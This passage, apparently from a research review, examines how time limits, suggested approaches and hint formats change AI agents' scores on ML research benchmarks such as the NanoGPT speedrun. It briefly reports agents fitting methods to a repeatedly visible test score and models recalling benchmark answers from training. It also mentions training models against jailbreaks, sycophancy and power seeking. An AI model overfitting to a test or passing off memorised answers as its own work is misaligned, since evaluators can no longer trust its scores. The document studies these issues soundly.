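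Scores can also be lower because the best attempt wasn't selected. On MLE-bench, Brilliantov and colleagues compared one 24-hour session with several independent sessions of up to six hours each. With GLM 5.2, the long session beat 69.3% of human entries on average and the short ones 64.2%. If the evaluator had used the hidden scores to pick the best submissions, the figures would have been 71.2% and 71.0%. So the short sessions produced work about as good as the long session's, but selecting by the agents' own validation scores often missed the best submission.

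The short sessions each made their own validation split, which may have made their scores hard to compare. The test didn't isolate the effect of session length, because the prompt allowed each short session only one full training run, while the long session had no such limit and had additional tools.

### What the last hours add

Scores improve more slowly toward the end of long runs. On the concrete and function-ordering tasks, the score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run and by about 2 in the last quarter. Giving the finished work to a new run of the same model for another hour added only half a point (95% CI −1.0 to 2.0). The new run had none of the earlier conversation, so an uninterrupted extra hour might have helped more.

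*ResearchGym* (2026) reports that agents' gains on AI research tasks came early and typically leveled off after about nine hours. Agents then spent more of their effort on retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments.

A limit can also be too short for an agent to make much progress. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks that should be neither too easy nor too hard for another model. Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when its limit went from 45 minutes to three hours. The agent needed time to run the other model on a draft, see how hard it was, and adjust it. The longer limit also changed which group of tasks the agent did best on.

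*Into the Unknown* (2026) compared runs of different lengths under a single limit. Across 105 research submissions by nine agents, it found no evidence that longer runs produced better work, even within the same agent. But an agent may work longer on a paper because it is having trouble, which could hide a real benefit of extra time. Opus's gains on the aircraft task are much better evidence about what more time would do, because they came from changing the limit while keeping the task the same.

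### Reporting the limit with the score

Evaluators should report each score with its stated time limit, because the same model can score quite differently and change rank under another limit. On Terminal-Bench (2025), a benchmark of command-line tasks, OpenBlock Labs gave its agent 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks allow five. The maintainers replaced its leaderboard score with a footnote until the company resubmitted. That seems fair, but evaluators should take the same care when comparing scores from separate papers, where nobody checks that the limits match.

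The report should also give the enforced limit if it differs from the stated one, the average share of time used, and the share of runs that the scaffold cut off. With these figures, a reader can see that Fable scored 54.6% while using 86% of the limit, and that at an eighth of the limit, more than a quarter of Astra's runs ended at the cutoff.

A shorter time limit can lower an agent's score even when the agent uses only a small share of its time. Opus used only 32% of its eight hours on the aircraft task, so an evaluator might reasonably have cut the limit to four hours to save money. Opus would then have scored about 14 points lower and still have stopped with most of its time unused.

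## Suggesting an approach to the agent

Persistence prompts and time signals leave the agent to decide what to try. An approach suggestion makes part of that decision for it.

### What a suggestion takes out of the task

A research project involves choosing a question, choosing a method, implementing it, reading the result and deciding whether to drop the method. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, use a similar list, but theirs ends with writing the code. The table applies the longer list to the speedrunning task, in which the agent must make a training script faster:

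| Step | Without a suggestion | With the suggestion to try the Muon optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | The benchmark has already done this | The same |
| Choose a method | The agent weighs changes to the optimizer, the model and the data | The evaluator has done this |
| Implement it | The agent writes the code | The same |
| Read the result | The agent judges whether a small gain is real | Easier, because the agent expects a gain |
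| Decide whether to drop it | The agent doesn't know if the method can work | Easier, because a failure probably means a bug |

The last two rows depend on the agent trusting the evaluator. An agent that assumes the suggestion is correct will look for a mistake in its code when the first test fails, while an agent without the suggestion might reasonably give up.

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and methods are worth pursuing and when to drop them. Most benchmarks fix the question, so an agent can show taste only by choosing a method and deciding whether to continue with it. If the prompt suggests an approach, the agent no longer has to choose one and can more easily decide whether to continue, so two agents that differ only in taste may get the same score.

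An agent given no suggestions can also score well without having taste, because the model may remember the published solution from training. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reduces this risk by using Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data ends before the papers under study appeared. It compares the agent's decisions with the human researchers' at each stage and varies how detailed a research direction the agent receives. But agreement with the humans is an imperfect measure of taste, since a different method might have worked as well or better.

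### A model of choosing and carrying out

Suppose an agent tries one approach per run. Let p(a) be the chance that it chooses approach a, and q(a) the chance that it makes that approach work. Then

chance of success = Σ p(a) × q(a)

where the sum runs over all the approaches the agent might choose. A perfect hint sets p to 1 for the best approach and 0 for the others, so the chance of success becomes the q of the best approach.

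Take five approaches that the agent is equally likely to choose. It can make one of them work 60% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Without a hint, its chance of success is

0.2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.16

With a perfect hint it is 0.60. The hint has nearly quadrupled the success rate, although the agent is no better at implementing anything.

Hints can also change which agent comes first. Here are three hypothetical agents facing the same five approaches:

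| Agent | Chance of choosing the best approach | Chance of making it work | Success without a hint | Success with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Agents A and B are indistinguishable when both have the hint. Without the hint, agent C does better than A because it chooses its approach well, but it scores half as much as A when both have the hint.

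An evaluator can make up for an agent's poor choices by running it several times. Five independent runs by agent A without the hint have a 1 − 0.84⁵ = 0.58 chance of producing at least one success, which is almost as high as the chance for one run with the hint. This is useful only if someone can recognize the successful run. If the evaluator has to pick one of the five at random, the chance of picking a success is only 0.16.

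The runs also have to be independent, and copies of one model tend to favor the same approaches. The table shows how much this matters for agent A:

| Design | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One run, no hint | 0.16 |
| Five runs that all repeat one randomly chosen approach | 0.38 |
| Five independent runs | 0.58 |
| One run with a perfect hint | 0.60 |
| Five runs, each with a different approach assigned to it | 0.67 |
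| Five runs with a perfect hint | 0.99 |

The second row still assumes that the agent's success in implementing the approach varies between runs. If every run also makes the same mistakes, five runs are no better than one. Assigning a different approach to each run avoids this repetition and doesn't require knowing which approach is best, but someone has to supply the approaches.

If agent A, which otherwise chooses at random, follows a hint to one of the four poor approaches, its chance of success drops from 0.16 to 0.05. More generally, if a hint names the best approach with probability h and a poor one otherwise, an agent that follows it succeeds with probability 0.6h + 0.05(1 − h). The hint improves an agent's chances only when h is higher than the agent's own probability of picking the best approach, which is 0.2 for agent A and 0.8 for agent B.

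### Ideas for GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark from seven competitions held at machine learning conferences. A score of 0 matches the organizers' starting solution and 100 matches the best human entry. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in a general-purpose scaffold, gave it eight attempts at each task and counted only the best one. An attempt could last up to 50 steps and five hours, or twice that for rainfall prediction.

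In a second version, the agent also received an idea from a leading paper or a top competitor's report. In a third, the idea came from a separate system based on o1, which read the literature and proposed methods:

| Competition | No idea | Human idea | Machine idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rainfall from satellite images | 47.5 | 12.3 | 39.4 |
| Recovering backdoor triggers | 10.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
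| Merging language models | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Recommending products | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Locating actions in videos | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Learning from a few examples | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Making a model forget data | −18.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Average | 5.4 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

On average, human ideas appear to hurt and machine ideas appear to help, largely because of the rainfall task. Without that task, the averages are −1.6 with no idea, 2.1 with human ideas and 1.7 with machine ideas, so both kinds seem to help. If the forgetting task is left out instead, the agent scores much higher with no idea than with either kind.

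Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did well on rainfall because similar solutions, such as variants of the image network U-Net, are easy to find online. The human idea may have led the agent away from a method it could already implement. If so, it was a bad hint for this agent, even though it came from strong human work.

A second analysis looks more favorable to human ideas. Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if it closed at least 5% of the gap to the best human entry, and found that supplied ideas, especially human ones, raised the chance of success over several attempts. This is consistent with the table above, where the agent passed 5% on three tasks with human ideas and on two without. Its rainfall scores of 47.5 and 12.3 each count as one success, so the large loss on that task doesn't affect the count.

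The researchers also compared three ways of using eight attempts: one idea eight times, two ideas four times each, or four ideas twice each. The results did not clearly differ. If the main obstacle is implementation, switching to another idea won't help much.

There is good reason to think it was. Another model in the same scaffold, Google's gemini-exp-1206, fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running its code. In the mathematical model above, if agent A could make the best approach work only 10% of the time, a perfect hint would raise its success rate from 0.06 to 0.10. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, so these scores are poor evidence of how much a good idea would help an agent today.

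Choosing a promising idea to suggest is also hard. Zhang and colleagues had o1 rate how innovative the agents' methods were, and the ratings had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well the methods worked.

### When the correct solution lowers the score

*InnovatorBench* (2025) uses a much stronger hint, the reference solution itself. This raised agents' scores on tasks that involve designing a loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) or a reward, but lowered them on tasks that involve constructing, filtering or augmenting training data.

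The paper suggests that designing losses and rewards takes more exploration, which an agent given the solution can skip. On the data tasks, agents tried to reproduce the solution exactly but often couldn't write good enough code. Their own methods were presumably simpler and easier to get working.

The best approach therefore depends on who carries it out. If an expert can make a sophisticated method work 90% of the time but the agent only 10%, a simpler method that the agent can make work 40% of the time is the better suggestion. An evaluator who takes a hint from the winning solution may overlook this and wrongly conclude from a low score that the agent ignored the advice.

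### Nine agents with nine starting points

Evaluators can also influence an agent's choice of approach without naming a method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. Their score was the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

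Each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting direction. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to reweight the training data. The agents then devised and ran their own experiments, sharing findings and code through a forum.

The team of nine agents reached 0.97 after five days (800 combined hours of work), at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. In a second run, nine agents received no starting directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they recovered almost three times as much as the humans. That puts them a little below 0.69, so the directions added roughly 0.3.

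To see why, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods. Agents without directions soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, while agents with directions remained spread across the families. Assigning different approaches had the same advantage in the worked example.

The comparison is less secure than one between independent agents, because Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine in each condition and the agents shared their findings. Each team is therefore closer to one observation than to nine. The evaluators' list of directions also contained some knowledge of the field, which may account for part of the gain. Testing a list written by a model or drawn at random from a textbook would show how much of the gain came from variety alone.

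In the closest thing to such a test, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents made much less progress with these than with vague directions. Too many of the ideas came from a few families, again including self-training. The specific ideas also kept agents on plans that they would otherwise have dropped after an early bad result. But the comparison changed both who wrote the ideas and how detailed they were, so it is unclear which change caused the drop in progress.

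Prescribing a workflow also hurt performance. The agents had to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train in full and analyze the result, in that order. Agents without the workflow often ran a small experiment first to check an idea's main assumption. Wen and colleagues give no scores for the workflow or the pool of ideas, and did not validate either finding at full scale.

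The high scores should also be discounted somewhat. The agents could submit as many solutions as they liked and see the test score each time, which made the best method easy to identify but also let them fit their methods to the test. On new data, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. It made no statistically significant difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Both teams had the same access to scores, so that access is a bigger problem for the comparison with humans than for the comparison between the teams.

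### Experts' ideas as starting points

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested suggestions with many more repetitions in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained small open models to be less prone to faults such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks.

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the faults and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The contributors proposed 30 ideas for seven faults. The researchers then started each of 30 runs with one of these ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

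Along with the suggestion, the agents received instructions to implement the idea faithfully first and then improve on it, but they could abandon it if another method clearly outperformed it after a fair trial. The two groups of runs performed about equally well.

One likely reason is that the ideas were no better than what the agents would have found on their own. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero once Chen and colleagues excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods.

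Having that many attempts also makes the starting point matter less. An agent has time to recover if it wastes its first few attempts on a poor suggestion, or to find a good idea if it starts without one. GPT-4o had only eight short attempts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so a suggestion could affect a much larger share of its work.

Even the runs without a human idea included many suggestions, because every team began with a literature review in which other agents summarized known methods and gave instructions for reproducing them. In a test on sycophancy without internet access, a team with a review achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement and a team without one achieved 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs can differ by more than the gap between them. Still, Chen and colleagues tested whether it matters who picks the first idea, and they are right to say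 that they didn't test whether human ideas help.

They also tried assigning different ideas to different agents, as Wen and colleagues had done. Using jailbreaks and one small model, they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven whose agents all got the same idea and seven whose agents each got a different one. The teams with no human idea did slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the uncertainty in the results.

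The different ideas widened the search at first. Chen and colleagues measured variety as the entropy of method families among recent methods, which is 0 bits if every method belongs to one family and 3 bits if all eight families are equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all the teams were near 0.4.

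This is hard to reconcile with the large benefit that Wen and colleagues found. Their agents may have needed the directions more, because they ran an older model on a less familiar problem. A vague direction might also keep agents on different approaches for longer than a finished proposal, which they can test and abandon within hours. The gap between Wen and colleagues' two teams may also have been partly luck. Chen and colleagues' result is more reliable because they ran seven teams per condition, although it covers only one fault.

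An evaluator can also push agents away from their usual methods without suggesting a replacement. For two faults, sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues rejected every proposal that a judge model did not rate as surprising enough. The resulting methods scored higher than usual on sycophancy and about the same on power seeking. In separate conversations designed to provoke the faults, they did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

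### Is choosing the approach part of the test?

Some people consider suggestions fair because human researchers get them too. A new doctoral student usually receives a topic from a supervisor, and often a method to try first, and we still count the work as research. If a laboratory plans to use agents in the same way, an evaluation that withholds all direction underestimates how useful they will be. Wen and colleagues favor this kind of arrangement because they want to hand well-specified problems to agents so that people can work on vaguer and riskier ones.

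Others regard choosing the direction as the ability being evaluated. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by the Princeton team of Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), argues that agents can't learn to choose hypotheses, or to recognize that they should start over, by improving their score on a fixed metric. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar point in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He thinks the real question is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively, because that was the only meaningful part left to a human in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

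The comparison with a supervisor is limited because a supervisor's suggestion is an informed guess, while an evaluator often takes a hint from a solution already known to work. If a supervisor is right half the time, agent A's chance of success in the worked example is about 0.33, compared with 0.60 for a perfect hint. An evaluator who wants to imitate supervision should therefore use suggestions from experts who haven't seen the answer. Chen and colleagues did this, and their suggestions made little difference. The human ideas in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, came from work that had already succeeded.

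Wen and colleagues raise a different objection, that agents may not need taste. If taste means only choosing directions that turn out well, they find it "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". Anthropic similarly suggests that agents might make up for poor taste by running many cheap experiments.

How well this works depends on what each attempt costs. Suppose an agent has 50 equally likely approaches, and one works 60% of the time while the others never work. Choosing at random, the agent would need 76 independent attempts to match the 60% chance of success that a perfect hint gives it in one. At two hours each and Wen and colleagues' rate of $22 an hour, those attempts would cost about $3,300. At the $3,000 API budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each project, they could cost $228,000, and experts would have to grade 76 papers to find the good one. Trying varied approaches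 can therefore replace good taste in choosing one when experiments are cheap and a script can score them, but it is a poor substitute on long, open-ended projects.

Research taste also includes skills that a suggested approach would not supply, such as judging evidence. Kirgis and colleagues report that their agents proposed directions much like those in the original papers, then rejected them on thin evidence. Naming the right direction at the start would have given the agents an idea they came up with anyway. It might still have helped by making them less willing to give up on that direction, but their main weakness was in judging the evidence.

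Each way of supplying direction suits a different question:

| What the evaluator supplies | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| A problem and a way to score solutions | Choosing and carrying out an approach, combined |
| An approach known to work | Mostly the ability to carry it out |
| An expert's untested suggestion | Usefulness under a supervisor |
| A different direction for each of several agents | Parallel search when a person provides the variety |

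The first two rows correspond to Zhao and colleagues' record optimization and record reproduction. Running both on the same task gives a rough estimate of how often the agent chooses the best approach. For agent A, dividing the score without a hint by the score with one gives 0.16 / 0.60, or about 0.27. This is higher than the true chance of 0.2 because the poor approaches occasionally succeed. An evaluator can measure the agent's choices more directly by counting how often it tried each approach in the logs of the runs without hints.

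## Three kinds of hint in the NanoGPT speedrun

Zhao and colleagues ran record optimization and record reproduction on the same tasks, with the same models and search methods. Their benchmark is probably the most detailed controlled test of task hints so far. Some correct hints lowered the score on the speedrun. In the worked examples above, a correct hint could only help, because it improved the agent's choice of approach without changing its execution.

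### Nineteen tasks, each with three hints

The NanoGPT speedrun contest had produced 21 successive records by May 2025. In each task, the agent starts with the training script of one record and tries to reach the next. The team left out one of the 20 steps between records because it came purely from a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. That leaves 19 tasks.

For each task, there are three hints that describe the same change:

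- Pseudocode: an outline of the new code in simplified form.
- Text: a description in ordinary language of what changed and why it helped.
- Mini-paper: a summary in the style of a scientific paper, with an abstract, background and methods.

DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints from the contestants' code and notes, and the researchers checked and corrected the drafts. An agent received no hint, one of the three, both the pseudocode and the text, or all three.

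For the first task, all three hints name the main changes, including rotary embeddings (a way of encoding the order of words) and a new schedule for the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's weights). The text hint also gives the old and new learning rates, and the mini-paper has a formula for the whole schedule. These hints give much more help than "try the Muon optimizer" would, because they specify the method and many of its settings. The agent mainly has to write the code and get it to run.

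Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in five search methods. Each search had 20 attempts, and each attempt could run for up to an hour. The simplest method, flat search, makes 20 separate modifications of the starting script and keeps the fastest. The others build on earlier attempts, and two of them, AIDE and multi-AIDE, also go back to repair broken scripts. With three repeats of everything, this comes to

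19 tasks × 6 hint conditions × 5 search methods × 4 models × 3 repeats = 6,840 runs

The score on each task is the fraction of speedup recovered. An agent that gets a 10-minute script down to 9.2 minutes, when the next record took 8, scores 0.8 / 2 = 0.4.

The benchmark score is the unweighted average over the 19 tasks, although the speedups differ greatly in size. In the contest's own times, the first record to be reproduced saved 13.6 minutes and the last saved about 3.5 seconds. A script that runs one second slower therefore scores about 0.001 lower on the first task and 0.28 lower on the last. Small timing errors on the late tasks can change the average more than a real improvement on an early one.

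### Scores with and without hints

Without hints, no combination of model and search method recovered more than 0.2 of the speedup on average. The best result with hints was 0.46, by o3-mini with all three hints in multi-AIDE. The next table averages the published scores over the five search methods:

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
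| Text | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Mini-paper | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Pseudocode and text | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

With pseudocode alone, o3-mini looks about three times as good as R1. With all three hints, the two are nearly level, and R1 matches or beats o3-mini in three of the five search methods. An evaluator who tried only one format would get a very different estimate of the gap between the models depending on which format they chose.

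For o3-mini, adding the text and the mini-paper to the pseudocode usually did harm:

| Search method | Pseudocode only | All three hints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.40 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| Tree | 0.43 | 0.35 | −0.08 |
| Forest | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| AIDE | 0.41 | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| Multi-AIDE | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |

The standard deviations over three repeats are between 0.02 and 0.05, so the drop in score for flat search is clear, but the changes for forest and multi-AIDE could be due to chance. The headline score of 0.46 comes from the only search method in which the extra hints didn't lower o3-mini's score.

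R1 had the opposite pattern. It generally did worse with any single hint than with none, but it improved a lot when given the hints together. In forest search, it went from 0.07 with pseudocode alone to 0.40 with all three hints.

The averages for Gemini and Claude depend on a minority of successful runs. When Zhao and colleagues used the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs, both averages fell close to zero. Claude sometimes found a large speedup, but its crashed scripts eventually outnumbered its working ones.

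### Why a correct hint can lower the score

The researchers think R1 broke the code by trying to implement the complicated changes in the hints. Without a hint, it often left the script almost unchanged, which was unlikely to break it.

The hint probably hurts because the scaffold puts it into the prompt for every attempt. The search keeps the best of 20 attempts, so one broken script would waste only one of them, but an agent with a hint may spend the whole search on a single change that it cannot get right. An agent with no hint can try many modest changes and keep whichever works. In the terms used earlier, the hint makes the agent more likely to choose the best approach but less likely to make its chosen approach work.

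The search records partly support this account. R1 produced more broken scripts than o3-mini in the two search methods that include repair steps, so it was probably worse at fixing its own mistakes. Gemini's scripts crashed less often than the other models' scripts, but those that worked often left out the faster methods that the hints described.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3-mini made poor use of long prompts. R1 had instructions to include the pseudocode in each mini-paper. If it did, o3-mini had roughly the same information in both conditions, but it recovered 0.41 of the speedup with the pseudocode alone and 0.16 with the longer mini-paper.

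Prompt length can't fully explain the results, though, because o3-mini did much better with all three hints together, the longest prompt, than with the text or the mini-paper alone. The model seems to have needed a clean outline of the code. Adding other material around that outline seems to have hurt its performance, but less than omitting the outline did.

Some hints also contained mistakes. The sample text for the first task describes raising the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as a threefold increase, but the increase is 20%. An agent that relied on the word "threefold" would set the rate to 0.0045. This error passed the human check, and it is unknown how many others did.

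In a separate experiment, o3-mini had all three hints but started each task from the script it had written for the previous one instead of the human record's script. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human script, it recovered about 60% of the second. The hints describe changes to the human script, so they may have been hard to apply to a different one. Shortcomings in the agent's earlier scripts may also have carried over.

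### The FlexAttention documentation

The twelfth record cut the training time from 7.2 minutes to about 5 by switching to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing fast versions of attention, the operation that relates words to one another in a language model. METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI models can do, counts this record among the relatively shallow contributions in its history of the contest because the contestant essentially moved the script to a newly released library.

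The agents nevertheless did badly on it. PyTorch's developers released FlexAttention in August 2024, possibly after the training data of R1 and o3-mini ends, so Zhao and colleagues suspected that the models simply didn't know the tool. They added material from the blog post that introduced it, including examples of how to use it:

| | Without the documentation | With the documentation |
|---|---|---|
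| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini | 0.10 | 0.06 |

In speedrun time, o3-mini lost about five seconds out of a possible gain of 130. The differences are small, with a spread of about 0.01 on each figure, but the documentation clearly didn't supply what the agents lacked, since they recovered at most a tenth of the speedup with or without it.

Documentation gives less direct help than the three hints, since it explains a tool but not how to use it in this script. Here it lengthened an already long prompt and may have led the agents to attempt code they couldn't write correctly, although evaluators often assume that such background is harmless.

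### What the comparison leaves open

The benchmark numbers its hints from 1 to 3 by format, not by how much help they give, with 0 for no hint. For o3-mini, pseudocode (level 1) was the most useful single hint and the mini-paper (level 3) was the least useful, so plotting score against level would show little about how an agent responds to more help.

All three formats also reveal the whole change rather than just naming the method, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing what to try from the benefit of knowing how to implement it. A one-line hint such as "use FlexAttention" would have been a useful fourth format.

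The no-hint prompt also includes general advice on how to work, which the prompts with hints lack. An agent with no hint is asked to consider several ideas, plan the steps, write pseudocode for each and think about possible difficulties before it changes the script. An agent with a hint is asked to implement the ideas it has received and return only the code. This difference may partly explain why R1 did better with no hint than with a single hint. It doesn't affect the comparisons among hint formats.

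Memorization is a more serious problem for anyone repeating the experiment with newer models. The records are public, and a model that has seen them in training may already know what the hints would tell it. Zhao and colleagues raise this possibility but note that R1 and o3-mini still didn't accurately reproduce the records' speedups.

By 2026, some models could recall NanoGPT speedrun records. METR (2026), in a July report on what agents achieve per dollar, describes early runs that started from the twelfth record. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and then named the method of the fourteenth record. When METR asked Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 directly, both could list specific later records. GPT-5.5 didn't mention remembering anything, but its changes closely resembled three of the later records. METR discarded these runs as evidence.

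Without the hint, the original 19 tasks test whether such a model recalls the next record and can implement it. This is closer to record reproduction, with the hint supplied from memory, than to record optimization.

The four models that Zhao and colleagues tested also date from early 2025 or earlier, so their difficulty with broken code and long prompts is poor evidence of how a current agent would respond to the same hints.

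### Agents on the speedrun in 2026

By March 2026, the contest had produced 77 records, and the best time was 1.43 minutes. Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR rates the ideas in all four as shallow to moderate, but adds that recent human records are similar. Nobody has published how closely people directed these systems or how many attempts failed, so the four records are weak evidence of what unaided agents can do.

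For its July report, METR started six agents from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. None of the models showed knowledge of later records. Each agent had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. The scaffold nudged agents to continue when they declared themselves finished, and METR's prompt included advice to explore ideas with a few training runs and confirm the good ones with eight runs. These hints encouraged persistence and gave general advice, and METR describes no suggested methods.

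Claude Opus 4.8 made the script about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the scripts again. The contest's maintainer considered about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's good enough to accept, and called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

Opus 4.8's gain of 1.5% is hard to compare with the 2025 scores because there is no next record to measure it against. METR estimates very roughly that a human contributor needs $2,500 worth of labor for each 1%, so the same gain would have taken people about $3,750 worth of labor.

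Intology, an AI research company, uses a measure closer to the original one. Its *NanoGPT-Bench* (2026) reports that coding agents recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made and used most of their computing to tune settings. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), people took five months to make that progress, while the agents had about 2.7 days on eight GPUs with no internet.

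### Records to copy, and none

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for them, has run agents on another track of the contest. Contestants on this track try to reach the target prediction error in the fewest training steps, and may change only the optimizer and related settings. The company's two large experiments in 2026 differed greatly in what the agents could look up.

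In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, beating the human record of 2,990. Kirgis and colleagues cite this as one case of agents beating people at improving a fixed metric. But the agents could read past records and the contestants' latest public proposals, and the company's staff intervened about 100 times. Most interventions were checks on progress, but some told an agent that it was focusing too much on one method.

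The winning script relied heavily on ideas that people had published during the contest. One was Contra-Muon, a variant of the Muon optimizer. Claude found it only because the staff had to restart Claude and the new session fetched the latest proposals. Before the final round, the human record had overtaken the agents' record. *The era of (auto) research*, a talk about the experiment (Bakouch, 2026), describes then restarting the agents with the recent human records.

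The agents also gave each other hints partway through the first round, when each wrote down its best directions for the other. GPT-5.5 had reached 3,296 steps on its own and got to 3,205 after the exchange, although it also had more time. In another round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

For the second experiment, in August, the company cut off the internet. It ran 18 models for a total of 153 runs, starting from a script that needs 3,290 steps. The best human claim at the time was 2,600. The share of this gap that an agent closes is the same measure as the fraction of speedup recovered, with steps in place of minutes. These are some of the best runs:

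| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% |

Fable 5's run lasted almost nine days and GPT-5.5's just over one. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so these are best results, not averages. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after the first day, or 8% of the gap.

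The agents received a rulebook and a short message telling them never to stop and to keep beating the current best. They got no suggested methods, but they knew that a better method existed, which an agent trying to improve on the best method anyone has found can't be sure of. That knowledge is a small hint, because it gives an agent a reason to keep searching when its first ideas fail.

Fable 5's 82% is therefore the best evidence that a current agent can make large gains on the speedrun without being told what to try. But Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and the ingredients that worked all resembled published ones. Most models came up with much the same ideas, and the better ones tested them more carefully and retried failed ideas after the script had changed. If that is right, a hint naming the method would do little for the weaker models, because they had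 mostly thought of it already.

GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments, and its 2,950 steps in May would have closed 49% of the August gap. The public records may explain some of the difference from 8%, but in May it also had far more time and computing power, notes from another agent and a less strict test for accepting a result. None of the 2026 experiments ran the same agent from the same script with and without a hint, so the effect of Zhao and colleagues' hints on a current model is unknown.

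The August rulebook contained one misleading piece of help, a slightly high estimate of how much results vary by chance. An agent that relied on it would dismiss some real improvements as noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. Measuring may not be what raised their scores, since stronger models may be more inclined to check.

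## Other ways to grade assistance

The three speedrun hints differ more in format than in the amount of help they give. In other evaluations, evaluators set several levels of help, from less to more, run the same task at each level, and report either all the scores or the lowest level at which the agent succeeds.

### Why help is informative when agents fail without it

An agent that fails all ten unaided runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, the rate at which ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. Two agents that score zero may also fail for different reasons. One may lack a single fact, while the other couldn't write the code even with a complete plan.

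*Memphis* (2026) gives a clear example from outside machine learning research. Its simulated task copies a job that an AI system called Seb attempted in the real world, and the score is a number of lamps. The hint includes much of what Seb had to find out, such as where to buy parts and that phone stands work well but are scarce. Over five random versions of the task, the hint raised the mean score of a different agent, Sol, from 1.0 lamps (95% interval 0.0 to 2.6) to 9.2 (7.4 to 11.2).

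The hint helped most with the stands. Without it, the agent rejected folding stands because it compared their price with the price of an electrical part instead of with its budget. So a score near zero came partly from one bad comparison, which a reader could not tell from the unaided score alone.

*The Agent's First Day* (2026) similarly used hints to find out why GPT-4o did badly on hard workplace tasks. Hints that simplified the planning raised its average score from 0.24 to 0.83, while letting the agent learn from repeated attempts added only 0.04. GPT-4o could evidently do most of the work once it had help with the plan.

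Evaluators concerned about dangerous abilities have a further reason to measure how much help an agent needs, because an agent that needs only a small hint today may have a successor that needs none. This reasoning assumes that newer models will improve at whatever the hint supplied.

### Two levels of hints for extending a paper

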